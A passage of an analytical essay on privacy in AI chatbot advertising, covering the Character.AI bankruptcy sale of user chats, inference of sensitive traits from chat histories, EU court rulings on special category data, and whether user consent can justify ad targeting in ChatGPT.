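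On 23 November, 42 attorneys general filed an objection to the proposed sale of Character.AI users' chats. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026). Users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The company stored each chat with the user's profile and internet address, and with a risk score if it had flagged the user.

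The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data without telling users, the states or the court. They said Character.AI had told users it would not sell their personal information. Its characters had sometimes promised more. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that told consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

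*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The terms exclude under-18 users' accounts and associated data. Adults' information will move with the platform so adult users can keep their characters and chat histories. Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will continue to run the service. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

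The exclusion removes the most serious objection for the minors Character.AI can identify, but it does not protect a fifteen-year-old who registered as an adult. The announcement does not specify what will happen to chats that a user who is now 18 wrote at 16, or whether the company will delete the excluded data. The buyer will also receive the AI models. Jones argues that the court should find out how Character.AI built them before allowing their sale, because the company may have used data it had no right to collect.

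The sale changes several parts of the information flow for an adult's chats, even if the app looks the same. The sender is now the bankrupt company rather than the user, and the recipient is a firm that did not exist when she wrote. She wrote to a character that seemed to keep confidences, on a service that had said it would not sell her information, but the company is now transferring her words to pay its creditors. Nissenbaum considered making use a sixth parameter because of company takeovers, and this sale shows why, since the new owner could continue to use the chats only to run the characters or could use them to choose ads.

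There is a reasonable case for transferring the chats, since some users have spent years with their characters and would be upset to lose them, and creditors have a claim to whatever the company is worth. But the buyer can serve the people who want to stay without having everybody's history. The court could require the buyer to follow the old privacy promises and honour deletion requests, and could allow each user's chats to move only once that user logs in and agrees. The buyer would then not get the chats of people who had stopped using the service, including adults who first confided in it as children.

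## Inferred traits and European data protection law

A woman asks an AI assistant for low-sugar recipes in March, why her feet ache at night in May, and where to buy cheap test strips in June. She never says she has diabetes, but anyone who read the three questions together would suspect it. A rule that protected only what she had said about her health would therefore do little for her.

### How ordinary questions point to an illness

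Each of her questions is a proxy, an innocuous topic that correlates with a sensitive trait. One proxy is often weak evidence, since many people without diabetes want low-sugar recipes, but several together can be strong evidence. The hypothetical figures below are for 100,000 users, a tenth of whom have diabetes.

| Users who ask about | With diabetes | Without diabetes | Share with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
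| Anything at all | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Low-sugar recipes | 4,000 | 9,000 | 31% |
| Recipes and foot pain | 1,200 | 900 | 57% |
| Recipes, foot pain and test strips | 600 | 9 | 99% |

The table assumes that 40% of people with diabetes ask for the recipes, compared with 10% of other people. The rates are 30% and 10% for asking about foot pain, and 50% and 1% for asking about test strips. It also assumes that, within each group, asking one of these questions makes a person no more likely to ask another.

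An ad system that inferred diabetes from the recipe chat alone would be wrong more than two times in three, but one that used the user's whole history would almost always be right. Profile-based targeting therefore makes proxies much more revealing, although a single question can be enough to infer a condition. On these figures, the question about test strips alone would put the chance of diabetes at about 85%.

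The ad system could use these clues without ever recording the word "diabetes", through the unlabelled groupings that Nissenbaum worried about.

### What a model can tell from chat histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a language model could learn about people from chats in which they had not described themselves. They paid ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete chat histories, and the users also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers used software to remove messages in which people stated such facts outright, for example by mentioning that they were single mothers. They then gave what remained of 1,057 histories to Llama 3.3, a freely available model, and asked it to guess each user's age, gender and country.

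The F1 score combines how often the model is right when it names a group with the share of that group's members it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. A program that always guessed the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model got a user's country or gender right, it had typically reached its final answer within the first 5% of the messages.

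The result for country is less impressive than it looks because Brazilians write in Portuguese, which makes their country easy to guess. Some place names may also have remained in the histories, since the paper describes their removal inconsistently, once as part of cleaning the histories and once as a step used only to count disclosures. For age, the model did only slightly better than a simpler statistical program, which scored 0.48.

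The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistanis, and correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An ad system that made the same errors would reveal the traits of people who fit the stereotypes and misclassify those who don't. For example, a female engineer in Lahore might never see an ad for a well-paid job because the system had classified her as a man in Texas.

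A group of 212 Indian participants also supplied their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories, so the researchers could compare what each source revealed about the same people. The table shows the score from their chats beside the best score from the other three sources.

| Trait | ChatGPT | Best of the other three | Which source that was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | Google searches |
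| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | YouTube searches |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | Google searches |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | Google searches |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | YouTube searches |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | Google searches |

Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, and searches were better for gender, religion and income. The videos people watched were the weakest source for every trait except religion. The gender scores make every source look more accurate than it was, because 174 of the 212 people were men and a program that always guessed "male" would have scored about 0.74. Still, the comparison weakens the argument that advertising based on chats adds nothing to what search companies already know. A company that held both chat and search histories could learn more than from either alone.

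Language models had already inferred personal attributes from public Reddit profiles in 2023 work that Zaman and Garimella cite. Their own study adds evidence from real, private chats, but it did not test whether the model could infer any illness. The study used Llama 3.3, and today's leading models are much stronger and would probably do better. Test strips are also a clearer clue than most of those the model had.

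### The special category rule

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids companies to process special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover health, religion, sexual orientation and the other subjects that Meta excludes from ad targeting, as well as a few more, such as sex life and genetic data. Processing includes almost anything a company can do with data, such as storing or analysing it, so the rule applies even if the data never leave the company.

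Explicit consent is the exception most useful to an advertising business. It means that the person expressly agrees to a stated purpose after a clear explanation. Other exceptions cover medical care and information that people have manifestly made public themselves, but none covers a company's interest in earning money.

The rule helps the woman who asked about test strips only if it covers facts that a company could infer. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has answered this question in four cases.

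### From a spouse's name to a pharmacy order

In August 2022 the CJEU ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law (case C-184/20) that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. If a man's declaration names his husband, readers learn his sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

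The court held that data fall under Article 9 if somebody could discover a person's sexual orientation from them by comparison or deduction. The wording had left this unclear, because Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction, noting that the GDPR defines health data using the word "reveal" and reasoning that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the protection.

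The CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), case C-252/21, applied the same approach to online advertising. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta linking people's Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. The court held that the prohibition applies if those visits can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or Meta was not looking for it.

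In the same judgment, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Chats mix the two kinds of data, since someone may mention an illness halfway through a request for help with a spreadsheet. The court also held that even though Facebook is free, its users cannot reasonably expect it to use their ordinary data for personalised ads without their consent.

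The case closest to the woman's questions is the CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024), case C-21/23. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Customers entered a name, an address and details of the product. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that the seller needed customers' consent to process data about their health.

The court held that such orders are health data. Its adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had concluded that they were not, according to LexisNexis' *CJEU Advocate General opinion* (2024). For the court, it was enough that an order connects an identifiable person with a medicine and its uses, even if the medicine is only probably for the person who ordered it. If the medicine is for an identifiable relative, the order may reveal the relative's health instead. The seller therefore had to ask for explicit consent.

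The court also held that EU law lets member states allow competitors to sue over such violations. In member states that do, a company that runs an assistant without ads could sue a rival without waiting for a regulator to act or a user to notice a problem.

The fourth case concerned how much data a company may use. SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024) reports that Schrems, a privacy campaigner, regularly received ads aimed at gay people. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but Meta could also identify his interest in the subject from his activity on websites and apps, according to a summary in Lawyers Week.

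The CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) held that Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. It also held that a company may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted ads without limiting how long it uses them or distinguishing between types. Schrems's lawyer told Fortune (2024) that only a small part of Meta's data would remain available for ads, even with users' consent, though this is one side's reading. The court set no specific time limit, but an assistant company that kept every chat for advertising until the user deleted it would find it hard to comply with the judgment.

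Under these judgments, European law protects data from which a company could infer a sensitive trait, even before the company has done so. It gives much less protection for traits that are not on its list of sensitive ones, such as being short of money. Zaman and Garimella repeat an argument from 2019 that European law gives people virtually no protection against inferred data, which is too strong after these judgments.

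### Applying the judgments to an assistant

A question about test strips closely resembles the pharmacy order because it connects an account holder with a product that has an obvious medical use. A request for low-sugar recipes resembles it less. The court relied on the link between a medicine and the conditions it treats, and it has not said whether a diet is enough. But the recipes help to reveal her illness when combined with the other two questions, so a stored history containing all three would almost certainly count as health data.

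The rule would still apply if an assistant company ignored past chats. An ad system that reads the question about test strips to choose an ad for the same screen is processing health data. The rule would also cover software that detects health conversations to keep ads away from them, since detection is processing too. The court said that the prohibition applies whatever the purpose, so even a protective filter needs a legal basis.

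In the pharmacy case, the seller needed explicit consent just to process the orders, so an assistant company may also need it to tell a user where to buy test strips. Unlike a use rule, Article 9 does not by itself separate the flow of information for advice from the flow for advertising. The requirement that consent be given for a particular purpose separates them, so a user who agrees to let the company use her health questions to answer her has not agreed to ads.

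OpenAI has been more cautious with ads in Europe than in the United States. It announced ads for 31 European countries in August 2026, according to Kitson's *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (2026). Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that they would start in late August. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and Sostav.ru's *OpenAI запускает рекламу в ChatGPT для пользователей Европы* (2026) reports that it would choose ads there without using chat history or memory. Its European ad policy makes explicit consent the legal basis for targeting, according to Engage's *ChatGPT lancia l'adv nel Regno Unito* (2026).

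This protects the woman from the most revealing step, combining her questions over several months. Her chat about test strips should carry no ads if OpenAI treats it as a personal health conversation. The recipe chat could carry an ad chosen from its topic alone. Few people would object to a cookbook ad there, but an ad for a glucose monitor would be harder to defend because the system would be treating an interest in recipes as a sign of illness.

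### Does the Digital Services Act ban these ads?

The Digital Services Act bans profiling minors for ads. For users of all ages, Article 26 also forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for explicit consent. If Article 26 covered AI assistants, they could not show European users ads based on profiles of their health, even with consent.

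Like the ban for minors, it applies only to online platforms, so it very probably does not cover private chats, which an assistant normally shows only to the person who had them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive either designation, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

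*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the other duties of a search engine of this size: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and transparency reports. These could help outsiders find out how OpenAI selects ads, but they do not include the Article 26 ban. The duties also apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU but accounts for only part of what people do with the assistant. Most requests for advice about an illness or a death may therefore fall outside them.

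The ban in Article 26 covers Facebook and Instagram because they are online platforms. If Meta brought its use of AI chats to the EU, it could not show ads on either service based on a profile of someone's health, even with that person's consent. OpenAI could show the same ad inside ChatGPT with the person's explicit consent. The law would treat the same inference differently depending on where the ad appeared.

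Some of these rules could change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier, leaked draft would have limited the special category rule to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have undone much of the court's reasoning about deduction. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal but added an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite a company's efforts to remove them. The package needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission's 2025 consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act also covered personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

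### Three ways of drawing the line

A lawmaker or company that wants to stop advertisers from using some inferences can define them in at least three ways. A topic list, such as Meta's, names subjects that may not influence ads. A deduction rule excludes any information from which a listed trait could be worked out, which is close to the European court's approach. An exploitation rule forbids ads that take advantage of a person's vulnerability, whatever kind of data is used.

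The three rules give different results for the woman with the test strips and for a man who writes that his wife died three weeks ago and asks how to cancel her phone contract.

| | Signs of diabetes | Recent bereavement |
|---|---|---|
| Topic list | Covers foot pain and test strips, but probably treats the recipes as cooking | Covers the chat only if the list names bereavement |
| Deduction rule | Covers all three questions once they point to diabetes together | Covers the chat only if bereavement is a listed trait, or if the chat reveals another one |
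| Exploitation rule | Allows an ad for a fairly priced glucose meter, but not one for a fake cure | Allows an ad for a probate solicitor, but not one that uses grief to sell an overpriced memorial |

A company can apply a list of sensitive topics cheaply, users can understand it, and outsiders can test it with simulated accounts. But the list misses proxies, such as recipes that hint at a sensitive trait but are classified as food. It also covers only the topics its drafters thought of, and the list in European data protection law does not include bereavement.

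A deduction rule fixes only the first of these faults. It protects more of the evidence for the same list of traits, so it helps in the diabetes case but does little for the widower. His chat might reveal his religion if he mentioned a requiem mass, or his mental health if he said he could not get out of bed. If he asked only about the phone contract, nothing he wrote would fall into a special category. Lawmakers could add bereavement to the list, but they would then have to add unemployment, debt, divorce and whatever else people confide.

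The exploitation rule fits the widower's case best, and European law already contains versions of it. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, one sign of undue influence is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. A death in the family clearly qualifies. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It is less clear that this ban covers the widower, because having lost his wife three weeks ago may not count as a social situation under the Act.

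Both provisions concern an ad's effect on a person, which makes them hard to apply in advance because someone has to judge the product, the price, the wording and the customer's state of mind. In an automated auction, the knowledge relevant under the directive could be divided between parties. The memorial company may not know that the man is bereaved, and the ad system that selected him does not assess whether the memorial is overpriced. The company running the assistant would also have to identify vulnerable people to protect them, and a record of who they are would be valuable to the advertisers it was meant to keep out.

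A rule against exploitation also permits the flow of information itself. If the glucose meter is good and the price is fair, the system may use everything the woman has asked since March to advertise it to her. She might be grateful, or dismayed that a company had diagnosed her before she had seen a doctor. In terms of contextual integrity, the adviser has still passed her questions to a seller of advertising, even if the price is fair.

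### Could a deduction rule cover all personal data?

The main objection to a deduction rule is that it has no obvious limit. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, a grocery order can suggest religion, and a list of the ads someone has seen can hint at an illness. The law firm blog Inside Privacy called the Lithuanian ruling a very broad interpretation likely to affect organisations significantly, and the law firm Bird & Bird read the pharmacy ruling as confirming that breadth. A scholarly commentary on the pharmacy case, *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, asks what limits, if any, the notion of sensitive data has.

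The log-inference study makes the objection more pressing. Llama 3.3 could often guess a person's religion from chats that no longer contained any statement about it. A long chat history may therefore count as special category data even if the user was careful, and the court's treatment of mixed data would then extend the prohibition to everything stored with it. The rule would also cover more data as models improved, even if people typed the same things. If all data is special, companies will ask for explicit consent to everything, and people will stop noticing the requests that matter.

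In the pharmacy case, the CJEU observed that classifying data as health data does not prevent a company from processing them if it satisfies one of the exceptions in Article 9. A very wide category could still be a serious burden for a hospital or a researcher. The extra burden is smaller for personalised advertising on a service like Facebook, because the court already requires consent for ordinary data. There, a wide reading of Article 9 mainly means that the consent must be explicit.

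The court has so far ruled only on fairly short deductions, such as from a husband's name to sexual orientation, or from a medicine to the condition it treats. A court could still hold that low-sugar recipes alone are too weak a sign of diabetes (31% in the made-up example), but that a history making diabetes nearly certain is strong enough. However, the judgments refer only to "a certain degree of probability", so a company can't tell whether that means 30% or 80%.

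A rule written only for advertising could avoid much of this problem by regulating what the ad system does with the data. The company could still store the woman's recipes and use them to give her better answers. It could also show the same cookbook ad to everyone who asked for low-sugar recipes, but it could not single out those whose other questions suggested diabetes. A regulator could check compliance with matched simulated accounts, only some of which had asked about foot pain and test strips.

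## Whether users' consent can justify the targeting

In March a woman opens a free ChatGPT account to plan a holiday. She allows OpenAI to personalise her ads and would like to see hotel offers. One night in October she writes that her husband has started drinking again, that he frightened the children at dinner, and that she doesn't know whom to tell. Under OpenAI's placement policy, no ad should appear with that message. OpenAI has not said whether it uses such messages to choose later ads, but if it did, it could cite the permission she gave in March.

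Consent can determine whether an act is wrong. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) cites the philosopher Heidi Hurd's example of an invitation turning a trespass into a dinner party. But a host knows roughly what she is letting her guests do. In March, the woman knew she would ask about hotels but could not know what she would write in October.

### What each setting authorises

OpenAI lets people refuse some uses of their conversations, whereas Meta offers no way to opt out. OpenAI's help page describes the choices available in places where it personalises ads.

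| Choice in ChatGPT | Does the user see ads? | What can influence the ads | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation on | Yes | The current chat, past chats, memories and earlier behaviour towards ads | Control over which chats count |
| Personalisation on, past chats and memory off | Yes | The current chat and earlier behaviour towards ads | Some relevance |
| Personalisation off | Yes | The current chat, general location and language | More relevance |
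| Temporary Chat | No | Nothing | Memory, which ChatGPT neither uses nor updates |
| Free plan without ads | No | Nothing | Some messages, and tools such as image generation and deep research |
| Plus or Pro subscription | No | Nothing | Money |

Turning personalisation off does less than many people would expect, because it only stops OpenAI from using stored information. If the woman mentions her husband's drinking while planning a family dinner, OpenAI may treat the remark as a passing reference and use the whole chat to choose an ad. To prevent this, she could use Temporary Chat, switch to the free version without ads and accept fewer messages, or pay for Plus or Pro. Subscribers to the cheaper Go plan still see ads and must return to the Free plan to use its ad-free option.

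She can also delete her ads data, meaning the record of ads she has seen and the topics OpenAI has used to choose them. OpenAI then stops using the data for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. But her chats remain, so OpenAI could presumably work out the same topics again unless she also turns off past chats and memory.

### What she could not have known in March

Solove distinguishes two legal approaches to consent. The American approach, called notice and choice, lets a company publish a privacy policy and treat people as having agreed if they keep using the service or don't opt out. European law requires express consent, so people must actively show that they agree. Solove thinks inaction doesn't prove agreement, because hardly anyone reads the policies. He cites a 2008 estimate that reading them would take a person about 201 hours a year.

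Express consent is better, but Solove argues that it also fails. In his example, an online shop offers a customer a 10% discount if she lets it track her for personalised ads. The discount is immediate and certain. To judge what she would give up, she would have to imagine everything she might later look at and everything an algorithm might infer from it. Solove, a privacy law scholar, admits that his own decisions about such offers are wild guesses.

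The problem is harder with an assistant than with a shop, because a shop's customers know what kinds of goods it sells, while a conversation with an assistant can turn to anything that happens in a person's life. Even if OpenAI had written a perfect notice in March and every user had read it, this woman could not have learned from it that her husband would start drinking again.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that a company cannot give users full notice in advance because it will find new uses for their data later. They also describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice short enough to understand leaves out important details, while a complete one would confuse even an expert. For instance, the woman can easily understand the phrase "past chats and memory", but she can't learn from it that three harmless questions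 may together reveal an illness.

Small disclosures also add up. Solove (2013) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that people should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of privacy cumulatively, which they cannot do when they face one request at a time. The woman might think it fair to trade any one of her chats for a better hotel offer, even if she would never trade all of them for the same offer.

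Contextual integrity treats consent as one transmission principle among many. A user's consent can replace the condition "only to answer my question" with "if I agree", but it does not settle whether an advertising seller is a proper recipient or whether people will still confide in an adviser that uses their conversations for advertising. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare the practice with medicine, where patients sign a consent form only after experts have judged that the treatment's likely benefits justify its risks. The patient's consent is therefore the last of several safeguards. They argue that consent has been almost the only safeguard in online advertising, and that a company that obtains it is allowed to do nearly anything.

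### Should adults be free to make the trade?

Many people knowingly accept advertising in return for free services, and some want the ads to be relevant. Solove thinks autonomy requires some freedom to make unwise or poorly informed choices, and he warns that a government that decided every use of data would control people's lives too closely. A ban would also fall hardest on users who can't afford to pay for the service. The woman might sincerely prefer getting hotel offers based on her past chats to paying a monthly bill.

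People take jobs and sign leases without foreseeing everything that will follow. Their consent still counts, but the law does not let a landlord enforce every term a tenant has signed. Solove proposes a similar approach to privacy, which he calls "murky consent". A click would give a company only weak and limited permission, and regulators could declare it invalid. The company would also have duties to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

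Under this approach, the woman's choice in March could authorise hotel ads based on her holiday plans. It would probably not authorise ads based on her message in October, because she did not expect that use and a loyal adviser would not sell access to her at such a moment. The approach keeps the trade that most willing users have in mind. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what is reasonable or loyal, and a company's lawyers will interpret those words in the company's favour. It would also deny ads based on a family crisis to the rare person who wants them, though they could ask the assistant for whatever they need.

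### People who never had a choice

The husband hasn't agreed to anything, and only his wife has a ChatGPT account. She would reveal just as much about him by confiding in a friend, and most people would accept that because she needs advice. Her need for advice doesn't justify using what she reveals for advertising, so her permission cannot easily replace his.

OpenAI could reply that the ads go to her and that it keeps no profile of him. The harm to him would often be slight, but it could be greater in a shared home, where he might learn from an ad for alcohol treatment on the family tablet that she has been talking about him. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), one person described sharing an account with a partner and learning about the partner's health from the chatbot. Another had looked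 for abortion clinics for a friend, in a state that bans abortion.

Consent by some users can also affect people who did not consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". Target learned which purchases suggest pregnancy from the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same pattern among its other customers. An assistant company could do the same with chats. Suppose 2% of a million users allow it to study their full histories. From those 20,000 people, it might learn that a certain way of asking about bank accounts often comes before a search for a divorce lawyer. The company could then apply that pattern to the current chat of a user who had turned personalisation off, because her setting would exclude only her own past chats.

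### What people say, notice and do

In surveys, people tend to dislike advertising in chatbots. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an exploratory survey of 48 people in April 2025, in which 4.2% rated ads in chatbot answers as acceptable and 64.6% as unacceptable. More than half expected such ads within a year. The sample was small, and the respondents answered before ChatGPT had any ads. One of their main fears was hidden advertising inside an answer, so the result is weaker evidence about the labelled ads that OpenAI places below answers.

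In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked four members of the queer community with technical backgrounds to examine an imaginary free chatbot that chose ads from intimate disclosures. The four worried that it would show casino offers to people who had admitted a gambling problem. They also concluded that its users would have no meaningful choice, since they might lose important features by opting out. This identifies the weakness of an ad-free option that comes with fewer messages and tools, though four people working for half an hour cannot establish how common that view is.

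People may also think an ad-free plan should protect their privacy more than it does. In *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 255 people in the European Union, about two thirds of them legal or technology professionals. While 69% of respondents thought a platform should collect less data from people who subscribe to avoid ads, only 17% thought it would. About a third said their decision to subscribe would be affected if the platform continued to collect as much data.

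The researchers also tested what happens in practice. They subscribed to the ad-free versions of Instagram, Facebook and X for a month with their own accounts, and compared the copies of their data that the platforms had to provide under European law. Instagram dropped four of its seven advertising-only files during the subscription, Facebook dropped five of 12, and X kept all six. Instagram and Facebook kept categories they had inferred about the users for advertisers, and X continued to record activity in two mobile apps. Two accounts are a small sample, and a platform might hold data that it left out of the copies. The study did not cover assistants, but it gives ChatGPT subscribers reason to ask what OpenAI stops collecting, since OpenAI promises on its help page about ads only that the ads will go.

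In an experiment with 179 Americans, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; later renamed *Ads that Talk Back*) tested whether people notice a disclosure. The participants believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality, and used it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some received ordinary answers. For others, the chatbot worked recommendations for particular products into its answers, either with no label or with a "Sponsored" link in the corner.

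Most people who received the ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and at most four people clicked it. The link opened a window that explained the targeting and showed the profile the system had built of the user. One person who looked called it creepy that the chatbot had worked out character traits from a few questions. A company in that position could truthfully say that it had told everyone about the profile, although almost nobody had learned of it.

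Tang and colleagues showed ads as often as they could and designed them to blend in, so people should notice ChatGPT's separate ads more easily. But OpenAI puts its explanation of each ad behind a menu. About 18 participants in the experiment typed questions or complaints about the ads to the chatbot, which would be natural in ChatGPT too. But by default, ChatGPT has no access to the ads shown beside its responses.

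Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans assigned female at birth who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Twelve worried about companies selling their data or using it for ads. Yet 15 felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot these questions, except on topics like abortion, so at least nine people held both views. All 18 were unsure how the companies handled their data. Only three had used privacy or security settings, for example to turn off memory or opt out of model training.

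Participants protected themselves mainly by saying less. Fifteen withheld information, and one had wanted to ask about a miscarriage but decided not to. This is some of the first direct evidence for the loss of candour that critics of chat-based advertising predict. It doesn't show how much of that loss advertising causes, because participants also feared the police and the government, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than to represent the public.

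The 15 participants who were comfortable asking for advice did not necessarily agree to ads. A company might still cite them as evidence that people accept the trade, and some people probably do. Several participants said their questions were not sensitive. Kaleva and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, many of whom wrongly assumed that rules such as HIPAA protected them. Someone with that belief may leave a setting on because she thinks the law already forbids what it allows.

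### Consent or pay in Europe

European regulators have had to decide when a choice between sharing data and paying is free enough to count as consent. Meta let people in the European Union choose between agreeing to personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram and paying for a subscription. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg data protection authorities then asked the European Data Protection Board whether consent obtained this way is valid.

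The Board replied in April 2024 with *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), which concerns large online platforms and behavioural advertising, meaning ads based on what a platform learns by tracking people. Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models* quotes the central finding that, in most cases, a platform will not obtain valid consent if it lets users choose only between consenting to these ads and paying a fee. The platform should consider offering another option, which, according to Mondaq's *Bytesize legal update pay or ok models for behavioural advertising podcast*, should ideally be free and without behavioural ads, though it may carry other ads. In a corrected paragraph, the EDPB (2024) also warns against a fee high enough to prevent people from choosing freely.

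The advertising trade body Alliance Digitale objects in its *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) that the Board invented a requirement that the GDPR does not contain, neglected companies' freedom to do business, and wrongly treated personalised advertising as incompatible with data protection. It is right that the law's text never mentions a free alternative. But the GDPR does require consent to be freely given, and a regulator has to say what that means when the only other option costs money. The Board also did not ban "consent or pay" models.

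ChatGPT's settings resemble what the Board recommended. A user can refuse personalisation and keep the normal message limits without paying. Whether this satisfies the opinion depends on whether an ad chosen from the current chat counts as behavioural. The October message, unlike an article on a news website, consists almost entirely of personal data. OpenAI's free version without ads avoids this difficulty, but it allows fewer messages, so a regulator might doubt that it is equivalent. For health and other special category data, European law would also require explicit consent.

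The European Commission was stricter with Meta than the Board had been with platforms in general. Mousavi and colleagues note that the Commission fined Meta in 2025 over its consent-or-pay model.

A case now before the EU's highest court concerns whether such services are free. In 2015 Facebook told people on its registration page that it "is and remains free", and a German consumer federation sued. The German courts dismissed the claim because users paid no money, and an appeal took the question to the EU court. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina advised the court that people pay when they hand over personal data and consent to its commercial use. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), she thinks a company may call such a service free only if it uses the data solely to provide the service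 or meet legal obligations. The judges need not follow her advice, and they did not follow their adviser in the pharmacy case.

Her reasoning partly supports both sides. If data are a form of payment, then people who exchange them for a service are making a real bargain, as the industry has long argued. But buyers normally know the price before they agree. In March the woman agreed to let OpenAI use whatever she might later write, and neither she nor OpenAI could have said what that would be worth.

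### Would a better-timed request help?

A company could ask for permission each time it wants to use a conversation. American law once required video rental companies to get a customer's consent each time they wanted to disclose what she had watched. Solove recounts that Netflix lobbied for a simpler rule, and that in 2012 Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watched for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people who give a single consent will reveal films they watched that they would have kept private if asked about each one.

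For the same reason, a request in October would be more informative than the one in March, because the woman would know what she had written. Kaleva and colleagues recommend explicit consent during sensitive conversations. But suppose OpenAI put a box under her message requesting permission to use it to choose ads. She is frightened, it is late, and she wants an answer. She might press "yes" to make the box go away, which Solove says people often do with such requests, or because she thinks she won't get an answer otherwise. She might also stop writing. Someone who has ten ordinary chats a day would see thousands of these boxes a year and soon stop reading them.

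The company could wait a week, until she is calmer, and ask her before it uses the message. This would give her time to think, but the request would be useful only if it identified the conversation. A notice that mentioned her husband's drinking could put her in danger if he saw it. A vaguer notice would be safer but would tell her less.

Consent works better when the user makes the request and her permission covers one purpose. If she asked to see paid listings for family counsellors near her home, the ad system would need only the service and the place, so the assistant would not share her account of the dinner or her husband's behaviour. She would know what she was asking for, and the permission could end with the search. Her request would not guarantee that the counsellor who paid the most was any good, so the company would still have to check its advertisers.

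A user who consents should also be able to change her mind. But withdrawing consent helps only if she remembers giving it. It cannot reverse what she has already done in response to an ad, and it may not remove what the system learned from her. Permission that expired automatically after each conversation would protect people who forget, but willing users would have to renew it with a click whenever they wanted tailored ads again.

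One of ChatGPT's existing requests to show ads can come at a particularly bad time. If the woman had chosen the free version without ads, she might reach its message limit halfway through the conversation about her husband. ChatGPT may then show a banner inviting her to upgrade or to select "Show ads", which would return her to the version with ads. She would have an obvious reason to accept, whatever she thinks of advertising, because she would want to continue the conversation. OpenAI could let a conversation like hers continue past the limit and ask about ads later.

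## How models could enforce limits on the use of conversations

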